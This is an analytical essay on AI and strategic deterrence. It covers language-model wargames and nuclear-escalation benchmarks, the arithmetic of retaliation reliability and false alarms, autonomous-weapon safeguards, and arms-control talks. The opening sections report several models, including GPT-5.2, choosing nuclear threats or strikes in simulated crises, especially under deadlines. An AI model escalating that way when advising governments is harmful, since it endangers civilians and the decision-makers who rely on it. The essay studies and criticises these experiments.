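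The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding the sentences raised DeepSeek's rate from 16% to 24% and raised the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM by about four percentage points. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

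Jensen and colleagues do not treat the differences between countries as bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The pattern may also depend on the questions the models are asked. In an earlier foreign-policy benchmark, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models acted most aggressively when they played the United States.

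All of these prompts and Payne's games were in English, and language can affect what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in both the benchmark and the tournament, which allows a rough comparison. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers on the benchmark, but reached the tactical threshold in 64% of its tournament games. Each benchmark question stood alone, while a tournament game gave the model many turns, a score and sometimes a deadline. Testing GPT-5.2 only with single questions would have badly understated how far it could escalate.

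### What the games can reveal about war

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating these experiments as wargames is a category error. Wargames are used to study human judgment under pressure, and a game between language models produces data only about language models. Payne partly agrees, since he offers his tournament mainly as a study of how models reason and says that researchers must compare models with people before using them to explore real crises. But he also uses the results to challenge theories about states, including the idea that a taboo restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie's objection is strongest there, because a model choosing to use a nuclear weapon in a game is not evidence that a president would do the same.

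Training texts may explain some of the escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie point out that private doubts rarely reach the texts models learn from. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested that writing on international relations pays more attention to escalation than to de-escalation, but they left the idea for others to test. Even if it is right, the results would still matter to a government that takes advice from such a model, because the advice would come from the same training.

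The prompts could also have encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". He responds to the charge of Cold War priming by pointing out that each model played both countries, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. This shows that the prompts did not determine the outcome, but measuring how much they raised escalation across all three models would require running the same games with more neutral briefings. He also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only some scenarios had one.

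Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was usually restrained because people rewarded harmless answers during its training, and that a deadline could overcome that restraint. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as the reverse, that this training makes models escalate. The 2024 results fit Payne's version better, since GPT-4-Base, which lacked this training, was far more violent than GPT-4. But GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions, so some of its nuclear attacks may reflect confusion.

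Nothing real was at stake for the models. Payne decided the winner by territory and did not count deaths, so a side could win by destroying its opponent's cities. He accepts that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Human players in a wargame are not in danger either, but they still feel some of that fear, as the RAND players did when the first simulated deaths changed the mood.

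The games also left out most of the context of a real decision. Each model in the tournament acted alone as head of state, with no generals who might object and no allies to consult. The benchmark's fixed options ruled out many compromises. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation. They also chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

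Payne replies that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that he wants to prepare for a world in which they influence the people who do. The experiments have not yet measured that influence. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together. One way would be to give only some teams of officers a model's advice in a crisis game, then compare what the teams do.

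## Why reliability and credible signalling depend on each other

Opponents in Payne's tournament learned to ignore GPT-5.2's threats because it so often failed to carry them out. A threat can also fail if punishment is likely whatever the opponent does, because the opponent then gains nothing by not attacking.

Deterrence works only if an opponent expects to suffer if it attacks and to be safe if it doesn't. The autonomous weapon has to be reliable for these expectations to be correct, and its owner has to signal credibly for the opponent to hold them.

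No published work seems to make this argument under the name "algorithmic deterrence", but several authors make parts of it. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) explains why threats need assurances. By his figures, American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts, despite the power behind them. He attributes this partly to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible also make its promise not to punish less credible. He also found that American national security strategies since 1987 contain, on average, 13 times as many threats as assurances.

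Pauly's main cases are attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear weapons programmes, so his evidence concerns compellence by human governments. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of assurances matters for deterrence too. Assurances may be easier to make credible in deterrence, because an opponent that has held back for years without being attacked has some evidence that holding back is safe.

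One of Pauly's explanations is that a country under pressure often faces several states that could punish it, and fears that giving in to one will not stop the others. An error-prone autonomous weapon creates the same fear with only one state involved, because the weapon may attack even if the government intends to keep its promise not to.

### Aambø's model

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) mathematically models a hypothetical coalition of states that jointly owns a deterrent, such as nuclear weapons. Each member judges from its own evidence whether an attack has occurred, and the coalition retaliates if enough members vote to do so. *R* is the probability that the coalition retaliates after a real attack, and *F* is the probability that it retaliates when there has been no attack.

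An attacker gains *B* if the coalition does nothing. If the coalition retaliates, the attacker gains nothing and suffers a cost *C*. The average result of attacking is therefore

(1 − *R*) × *B* − *R* × *C*.

An attack is worthwhile only if this is above zero, so deterrence holds when *R* is at least *B* / (*B* + *C*). If the gain, *B*, equals the harm from retaliation, *C*, then *R* must be at least 50%. If the harm is nine times the gain, 10% is enough.

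Aambø compared seven ways of dividing votes among four members, using 14 sets of assumptions about each member's accuracy. Equal votes were best on average at separating attacks from false alarms. Giving more weight to members with better technology worked almost as well, and better than equal votes when those members really were more accurate. The worst scheme gave one member the only vote, which Aambø compares to NATO's present arrangement, where the country that owns the weapons controls their use.

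Equal votes averaged 0.93 and the single vote 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 0.72 is too low, apparently because the calculation leaves out part of the area under the curve that gives the score. In all 14 sets, the member with the only vote was more likely to choose retaliation after an attack than without one, so its scores must all be above 0.5, yet the lowest published one is 0.43. Including the missing area raises the average to about 0.79, which is still the worst of the seven.

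When the votes counted equally, the best threshold was usually two out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although his definition requires more than half. This rule gave an average *R* of 92% and an average *F* of 12%, excluding one set in which the votes were nearly random. At that *R*, an attack would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than about 11.5 times the loss.

Aambø chose the threshold that maximised *R* − *F*, a standard measure in medical testing. This measure gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of wrongful retaliation. Few governments would accept that weighting for nuclear weapons, or tolerate a 12% chance of using them in response to a false alarm.

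### Four detectors instead of four governments

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose a state has four detectors whose errors are independent. Each recognises 80% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless incidents, and a weapon fires automatically when enough detectors report an attack. The results for this hypothetical system follow from Aambø's formulas.

| Detectors that must agree | *R* | *F* | *R* − *F*, in percentage points |
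| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.8% | 18.5% | 81.3 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 1.4% | 95.9 |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.05% | 81.9 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.0006% | 41.0 |

If *B* equals *C*, the first three rules deter, but the last, which requires all four detectors to agree, fails because its *R* of 41.0% is below 50%. A state using that rule would almost never fire by mistake, but an attacker would escape punishment 59% of the time. The rule would be enough if the attacker's loss from retaliation were twice its gain, since *R* would then need to be only 33%.

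A weapon that fires when any single detector raises an alarm is the best deterrent by Aambø's condition. This weapon would also fire in 18.5% of harmless incidents, but that doesn't affect its ranking because the condition depends only on *R*.

### The cost of punishing an opponent that held back

*F* is missing from the condition because Aambø compares attacking with a result of zero for holding back. Zero is too generous if the weapon might fire anyway. The following extension, which is not in Aambø's paper, assumes that wrongful punishment costs the opponent as much as deserved punishment. Holding back then costs it *F* × *C* on average, and deterrence requires

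*R* ≥ (*B* + *F* × *C*) / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose *B* equals *C*, *R* is 60% and *F* is 30%. The original condition is met because *R* is more than one half, but the extended condition requires *R* to be at least 65%, so deterrence fails. If *B* and *C* are both 1, the opponent loses 0.2 on average by attacking and 0.3 by holding back. Attacking is therefore the better of its two options, even though it would prefer peace with a reliable neighbour.

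The correction is smaller when *R* is high. With Aambø's averages of 92% and 12%, it lowers the largest gain that the coalition could deter from 11.5 to 10 times the cost.

Rearranging the condition shows what severe punishment can and cannot achieve:

(*R* − *F*) × *C* ≥ (1 − *R*) × *B*.

The left side is the extra punishment an opponent can expect if it attacks, and the right side is its expected gain. In the example with 60% and 30%, deterrence works again once the punishment is at least a third greater than the gain. But if *R* and *F* are equal and below 100%, the left side is zero, and no punishment is severe enough to deter an attack. Pauly illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains of being whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, and so says whatever he likes.

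*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) is a precedent for including wrongful punishment. It models cyberattacks whose victim may not know who attacked, or whether anyone did. The attacker keeps its gain even if the victim retaliates, so it compares that gain with the cost of retaliation multiplied by how much attacking raises the risk of retaliation. In Aambø's notation, deterrence requires *R* − *F* to be at least *B* / *C*.

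This version applies when retaliation punishes the attacker but leaves it with its gain. For example, a state that seizes an island may still hold it after its ports have been bombed. The best rule is then to retaliate only when two detectors agree, which deters gains of up to 96% of the harm retaliation does to the attacker. If retaliation also takes the gain away, as when it sinks the landing force, firing on a single alarm deters larger gains because it hardly ever misses an attack. Both versions describe only the opponent's incentives, but the defender would also suffer in a war that began by mistake, so it has reason to keep *F* much lower than deterrence alone requires.

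Baliga and colleagues show that fewer false alarms also strengthen deterrence by making human defenders more willing to retaliate. A government wants to punish only the guilty, so if its alarms are often false, it will hesitate to act on a real one. In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible. Officials who remember such a mistake have good reason to wait for more evidence next time, and an attacker may benefit from the delay.

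Frequent false alarms make a human in charge hesitate, which lowers *R* because retaliation becomes less likely. Software that fires at a fixed threshold responds the same way however many false alarms there have been, so they leave *R* unchanged and raise *F*. Automation can therefore make the threat more credible while weakening the assurance, which is a form of Pauly's dilemma.

### What the opponent believes

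An opponent does not know the true *R* and *F*, so it acts on its estimates. Johnson writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how severe or likely punishment is. A state uses costly signals and public commitments to raise its opponent's estimate of *R*, and assurances to lower the opponent's estimate of *F*.

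The opponent has better evidence about *F* than about *R*. Each time one of its patrols passes the weapons unharmed, the opponent has more evidence that *F* is low, and 300 such passes would rule out an *F* above about 1%, provided the settings stayed the same. It could observe *R* directly only by attacking. Until then it has to rely on tests, displays and official claims, all of which the owner can fake.

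The table shows how reliability and belief combine when *B* equals *C*. The reliable system has an *R* of 95% and an *F* of 1%. The unreliable system has an *R* of 60% and an *F* of 30%, as in the earlier example.

| | Opponent thinks the system is reliable | Opponent thinks the system is unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reliable system** | Holds back, and suffers a wrongful strike in 1% of harmless incidents | Attacks, and suffers retaliation 95% of the time |
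| **Unreliable system** | Holds back at first, but suffers a wrongful strike in 30% of harmless incidents | Attacks, and escapes retaliation 40% of the time |

A reliable system is wasted as a deterrent if the opponent doesn't believe it works, because the two sides can then fight a war that accurate information would have prevented. Soviet secrecy about Perimeter created this danger. It could also arise during the trust gap that Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, since a rival's officers have even less chance than a technology's users to learn how well it works. Better signalling could help in such cases because the state has a real capability to demonstrate.

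An unreliable system can deter for a while if the opponent overrates it. A state might exaggerate its system's performance or, as Schwartz and Horowitz warn, claim to have a system that does not exist. *Synthetic Deterrence* (2026), a paper on the programme of a British conference in June 2026, considers a newer method, in which states replace real weapons demonstrations with AI-generated simulations. Claiming to have a nonexistent system is in one respect safer than fielding a faulty one, because it creates no risk of accidental firing.

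An unreliable system's wrongful strikes soon damage its reputation. Suppose the opponent is 90% sure that a system is the reliable one in the table. The unreliable system is 30 times as likely to strike wrongly (30% against 1%), so one wrongful strike cuts the opponent's confidence to 23%. The opponent would still expect to do better by holding back. A second wrongful strike cuts its confidence to about 1%, and it would then expect to do better by attacking. Confidence recovers slowly, because the reliable system is only 1.4 times as likely as the unreliable one to hold fire in a harmless incident. The system must hold fire in ten such incidents to make up for one wrongful strike.

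If a system is unreliable and the opponent knows it, its owner risks accidents without gaining deterrence. Signalling cannot fix this, because an honest account of the system's reliability would confirm the opponent's opinion, and the system's record of wrongful strikes would give the opponent reason to doubt a false one. The owner would have to make the system more reliable, then wait for its record to improve.

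### Automating the signal instead of the shot

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a state to make its resolve more believable. Before a dispute begins, and before the state knows how much it will care about the outcome, it commits to a rule that turns its later resolve into a visible action. An algorithm could carry out the rule, for example by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. If the opponent attacks, people in the government still decide whether to fight.

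Because the rule fixes the meaning of the action in advance, the state can signal with the cheapest action that an opponent would notice. The rule can also reverse the meaning, so that the state acts only when it is not resolved and doing nothing signals resolve. This saves money if the state will probably turn out to be resolved, because it will then probably not have to act.

Sawada and colleagues compare the proposed rule with staking a government's reputation on a threat. Such a threat deters well if backing down would badly damage that reputation, but it can then force a state to fight over something it would otherwise have given up. If the damage would be small, states bluff, and a challenger who tests a threat sometimes finds that the state meant it. When governments cannot make the damage large enough to prevent bluffing, the proposed rule leaves the defender better off and makes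 war less likely.

These results come from a mathematical model in which the action always reflects the state's true resolve and the opponent knows the rule. A real algorithm might misjudge its government's resolve and send the wrong signal. The opponent would also have to trust that nobody had changed the code, because it can't see the code, just as it can't see a weapon's settings. The proposal avoids automatic fire, but it still depends on the software being reliable and the opponent believing that it is.

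### Brinkmanship without reliability

The extended condition allows for Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", which works by making disaster possible and so seems to contradict the argument that credible signalling depends on reliability. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 by crossing a line if no nuclear war followed, and would lose 100 from nuclear retaliation. If crossing the line brings a 2% risk of nuclear war and holding back brings a 0.5% risk, the expected extra punishment is 1.5. This exceeds the expected gain of 0.98, so the threat deters. If holding back brings a 1.5% risk, the extra punishment is only 0.5, and the threat fails.

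The argument therefore justifies requiring that the danger fall when the opponent complies, but it does not justify requiring systems that almost always retaliate after an attack.

The Estonia experiments are harder to reconcile with even this weaker claim. In the first, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of a nuclear launch about as much if NATO held back as if it crossed the line. The extended condition implies that automation should then have had little effect on support for crossing the line, but support fell. It also fell among MPs, although the gap between their estimates of the two risks narrowed slightly.

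Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may make nuclear coercion more effective, because brinkmanship aims to increase the target's sense of risk. Participants may also have felt that a war they had provoked would be worse than one that started by accident, a difference the formula does not include. The condition describes what a calculating opponent would do, and these participants seem to have decided on other grounds. However, they answered only once, about an imaginary threat, so the experiments cannot show how a government would behave after months of facing a launch system it thought might fire at any time.

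Believable threats do not guarantee peace either. In Payne's tournament, Claude and GPT-5.2 each played a game against itself in which each side rated the other as highly credible. Claude's game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the players' assessments of each other mattered more than their firmness.

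### Whether ambiguity deters better

Governments often keep their red lines vague, hoping that opponents will stay well away from them. This vagueness can work for *R*. An opponent that thinks *R* is equally likely to be 90% or 20% will act as if it were 55%, which is enough to deter it when *B* equals *C* and *F* is no more than 10%. An opponent that dislikes uncertainty will be more cautious still. Abbas worries in *Artificial Intelligence Deterrence and the Psychology of War* that AI could remove this useful doubt, because leaders who think they can predict a rival's response may become confident that they can control a war.

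Doubt about *F* has no such benefit, because it only makes holding back look less safe. A state can therefore gain by being vague about how hard it would hit back, but it should be clear about what an opponent can do without being attacked. Autonomous weapons make it difficult to do both, because the same hidden settings determine how readily they respond to an attack and how readily they fire on a harmless ship.

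Vagueness about resolve can also weaken deterrence. In the model by Sawada and colleagues, challengers test a defender because they are unsure whether it is serious. MPs in the Estonia experiments were less willing to cross the line when the nuclear threat was explicit than when Putin left it vague. Clear rules need not be harsh, though. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance may do best to promise less retaliation after attacks whose origin is especially unclear.

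### Weapons reliable enough to strike first

Better sensors and more accurate weapons help a state retaliate against the right target, but they also help it attack. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn that new technologies may achieve effects once reserved for nuclear weapons and so create incentives for pre-emption. They worry that sensors everywhere, AI that processes the sensor data, and precise conventional missiles could together threaten mobile nuclear launchers.

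Horowitz doubts that such an attack would be easy. The attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers would keep moving while the weapons were on their way. At sea, small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines continuously. Arithmetic also supports his doubt. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only an 8% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% each, the chance would be about 60%.

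Those odds should discourage an attacker, but they may not reassure the state that owns the launchers, because its estimate of *F* includes the risk of a deliberate attack as well as a mistaken one. Suppose engineers cut the risk of a mistaken strike from 2% to 0.1%, but the improved weapons lead that state to raise its estimate of the risk of a planned first strike from 1% to 5%. Its estimate of *F* then rises from about 3% to about 5%, so the more reliable system provides less assurance than the old one.

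A promise may not be enough to offset this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties that also apply, on a smaller scale, to autonomous weapons. A state may mean its promise now but have much more to gain by breaking it once it is stronger, and its leaders or their aims may change. The objection is therefore sound for weapons that can reach a rival's nuclear forces, but much weaker for a gun that can only shoot down missiles aimed at its own ship.

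### Detectors that fail together

The figures for the four detectors all assume that the detectors err independently, but software detectors can share errors. Aambø makes the same assumption about governments and concedes that it is "highly unlikely" to hold, because allies share intelligence and influence one another.

Suppose that in 1% of harmless incidents something fools all four detectors at once, as sunlight on clouds might. If all four must agree before the weapon fires, *F* rises from 0.0006% to about 1%, roughly 1,600 times higher. An attacker can also cause a shared failure on purpose. If it blinds all four detectors in one attack out of five, *R* falls by a fifth under every rule.

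With both changes, requiring three detectors to agree gives an *R* of 66% and an *F* of 1.05%. Requiring the fourth to agree as well would lower *F* only to 1.00% and would halve *R* to 33%.

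## Agreements and design choices that reduce the danger

Designers can make detectors less likely to fail together by adding a sensor that measures something else, such as a radar alongside infrared cameras. Suppose a weapon that fires when three of its four detectors agree has an *R* of 66% and an *F* of 1.05%, and its designer requires a radar to report an attack as well. If the radar recognises 80% of attacks, raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless incidents and shares none of the other detectors' errors, *F* drops to about 0.05%, but *R* also drops, to 52%, which is barely enough for deterrence when the attacker's gain equals its loss.

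Most other safeguards also have drawbacks for the side that adopts them. The table starts with safeguards that prevent false engagements and ends with those that slow or contain the response to one.

| Design choice | What it costs in speed or survivability | What a rival could observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sensors | Time to wait for a second report, and more real attacks missed | The sensors, but not how the software combines them |
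| Limits on area, time and target type | Targets escape by leaving the area or outlasting the time limit | Where and when attacks happen, and what they hit |
| Human approval for chosen actions | Seconds or minutes, and a radio link that an enemy can jam | Very little |
| Delay before retaliation | Weapons that the enemy destroys during the wait | The delay, but only after an attack |
| Separate nuclear and conventional command systems | Money for duplicate equipment, and less doubt in an attacker's mind about what it can safely hit | Some of the satellites, radars and antennas |

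### Giving the software fewer chances to be wrong

Limiting the area a weapon can search reduces the number of harmless objects it can misjudge. Suppose a drone's software wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 harmless vehicles it examines. If it searches a district with 500 such vehicles, it will make one wrongful attack every two missions on average. If its operator confines it to a stretch of road with 20, the average falls to one every 50 missions. A time limit also reduces the number of harmless objects the weapon examines, and it can stop a weapon launched before a ceasefire from attacking after the ceasefire begins. Limits on target type help most when few civilian objects resemble the target, as with military radars.

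The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires limits of this kind. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack, because a commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target has already exercised some judgment.

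The directive and its senior review for autonomous weapons do not apply to unarmed vehicles or to autonomous cyber capabilities. This leaves out the surveillance drones that could make a nuclear power fear for its missile launchers, as well as automatic responses in cyberspace, where a very fast exchange is most plausible. Other rules may cover both.

### National rules under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

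The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended conditions, where image classifiers tend to fail. But it also tells officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a rushed update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also raised a danger that test statistics would miss. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to US forces. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick the weapon into killing civilians there.

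Hegseth has since ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo of 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and called for legal reviews within ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. There is a good case for this, since every hostile drone that reaches a base without defences is a false negative. The weak point is deciding what counts as a material change, because snow or a new kind of civilian drone could make an old test a poor guide even if the weapon is unchanged.

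The people who build the systems also have to follow the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps staff follow the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. But another government would learn more about whether the United States follows its own rules from this audit than from the rules themselves.

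China has published no comparable directive. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a drone that can be switched off during its mission is exempt. The American approach requires review of many more weapons but bans none of them outright.

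### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 60 countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. It extends much of the American approach to other states, which agree to test military AI for well-defined uses, train its operators and keep the ability to switch it off. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by the end of 2024, so its main effect has been on countries that are unlikely to fight one another.

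China and Russia do take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, but left open whether the agreement would be binding.

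The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty. When the conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November, the parties had agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may still recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

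Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block what a majority wants. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations when the question came before a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can decide by vote, so supporters could pursue the treaty there, but the states whose weapons matter most for deterrence would probably stay out.

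Even a binding treaty might do little for strategic stability, because the talks are mainly about protecting civilians. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. A coastal battery that predictably fires only on warships could be legal under both bans and still start a war by sinking the wrong ship. Rules on reliability would address that danger more directly. But Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that some participants at a meeting early in 2026 complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the draft.

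States also disagree about whether they need new rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. A state that doubts its rivals would obey a ban can cite existing law as a reason to refuse one.

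### Slowing the response

A government can make its weapons wait longer before striking back, without losing deterrence, if more of its force would survive. Suppose *R* is 95% and *F* is 1%, and the attacker's gain equals its loss. Deterrence then requires an *R* of at least 50.5%. If *R* falls in proportion to the weapons lost during the wait, the government could lose about 47% of them and still deter an attack. The wait would probably also lower *F*, since officers could use the time to check. A government whose whole force might be destroyed in the first few minutes has no such margin and would probably refuse to wait.

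The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association urges the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Unlike an ordinary human check, a firebreak would block such an action even if a tired officer was ready to approve it. But firebreaks are software, and a fault that blocked a legitimate order would weaken the deterrent.

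President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement rules out a fully automatic launch system of the kind the Soviet Union considered. It does not restrict the software that detects attacks or recommends responses, so a president could approve whatever the software recommended and still comply. Kimball objects that nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means or how anyone would be held to it.

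Horowitz thinks a wider agreement of this type is possible. States could use AI to recognise patterns in warning data but promise to keep a person in control of launch. He expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign. Those states have the most reason to automate, so the promise would be easiest to get from states that were unlikely to automate anyway.

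Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would slow escalation, because an enemy could disable the satellite that relays conventional orders and leave the nuclear one alone. Building two systems is expensive, and a state may prefer to keep them combined because the risk of nuclear escalation deters attacks on its conventional network. Separation helps only if the enemy has information about which system is which and trusts it, and its targeting software would need the same information.

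### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement offers as a model

Pauses are most useful if the two sides have something to tell each other. In the 1960s, Soviet and American ships and aircraft often harassed one another at sea, and several collided. Each navy had to guess whether a dangerous manoeuvre was bad seamanship, bullying or the start of an attack. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to make such encounters easier to interpret.

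The agreement regulated how the two navies behaved near each other without requiring either to give up ships or guns. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. They had to signal their manoeuvres, and as a rule the navies gave three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping or aircraft. After a collision, they exchanged information through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review what had gone wrong. The ban on simulated attacks made an aimed gun more informative, because a captain who was only showing off now had a reason not to aim it. Horowitz credits the agreement with a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict.

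He proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same lines, in which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. He leaves the details open, but in the example of the armed boats in a disputed strait, state A might tell state B before a patrol where and when its boats would operate and what they were set to defend against. If a boat fired by mistake, A might report the time, position and type of boat, recall the others that ran the same software, and later explain the fault.

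The recall would do more than the apology to convince B that the incident was an accident. Suppose B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If A would apologise after 90% of accidents and 70% of deliberate attacks, an apology raises B's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to only 56%. Recalling the boats at once is a stronger signal, because an attacker that did so would give up the advantage of surprise. If A would recall them after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the recall alone raises B's estimate to 89%. These percentages are invented. B could also confirm the recall on its own radar, but it could not see the fault in the boats' code.

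Notifications can also mislead, as Belarus's warning to Poland about stray drones may have done. Regular meetings would give the state receiving notifications a record to compare with its own observations. A state that reported many faults but never fixed them would soon lose the benefit of the doubt.

A naval officer can see where a gun is pointing but not how autonomous a boat is, so Horowitz thinks some doubt would always remain and expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. He adds that a useful report might also reveal a weakness the rival could exploit, or help the rival make its own weapons more reliable. The United States may be especially cautious about this with China.

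### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China took a small step in this direction when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a further exchange on AI's risks in November. Quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that their statements nearly matched, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

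InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, and that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what information each side would share. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian systems in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents at home, and then to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

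A misfiring naval drone might fall under the AI channel, the military crisis line or neither. Using the wrong line could delay a response by hours if the officials who answer it have no authority over the forces involved. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders, which would require the two sides to agree on the route in advance.

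The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that it should therefore be judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and not as arms control. That is a fair standard. Both governments could accept the channel while competing so hard because it does not require either of them to give up a weapon or slow its research.

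### Checking a promise about software

Inspectors can count missiles, but software settings that are hidden and easy to change give them nothing comparable to count.

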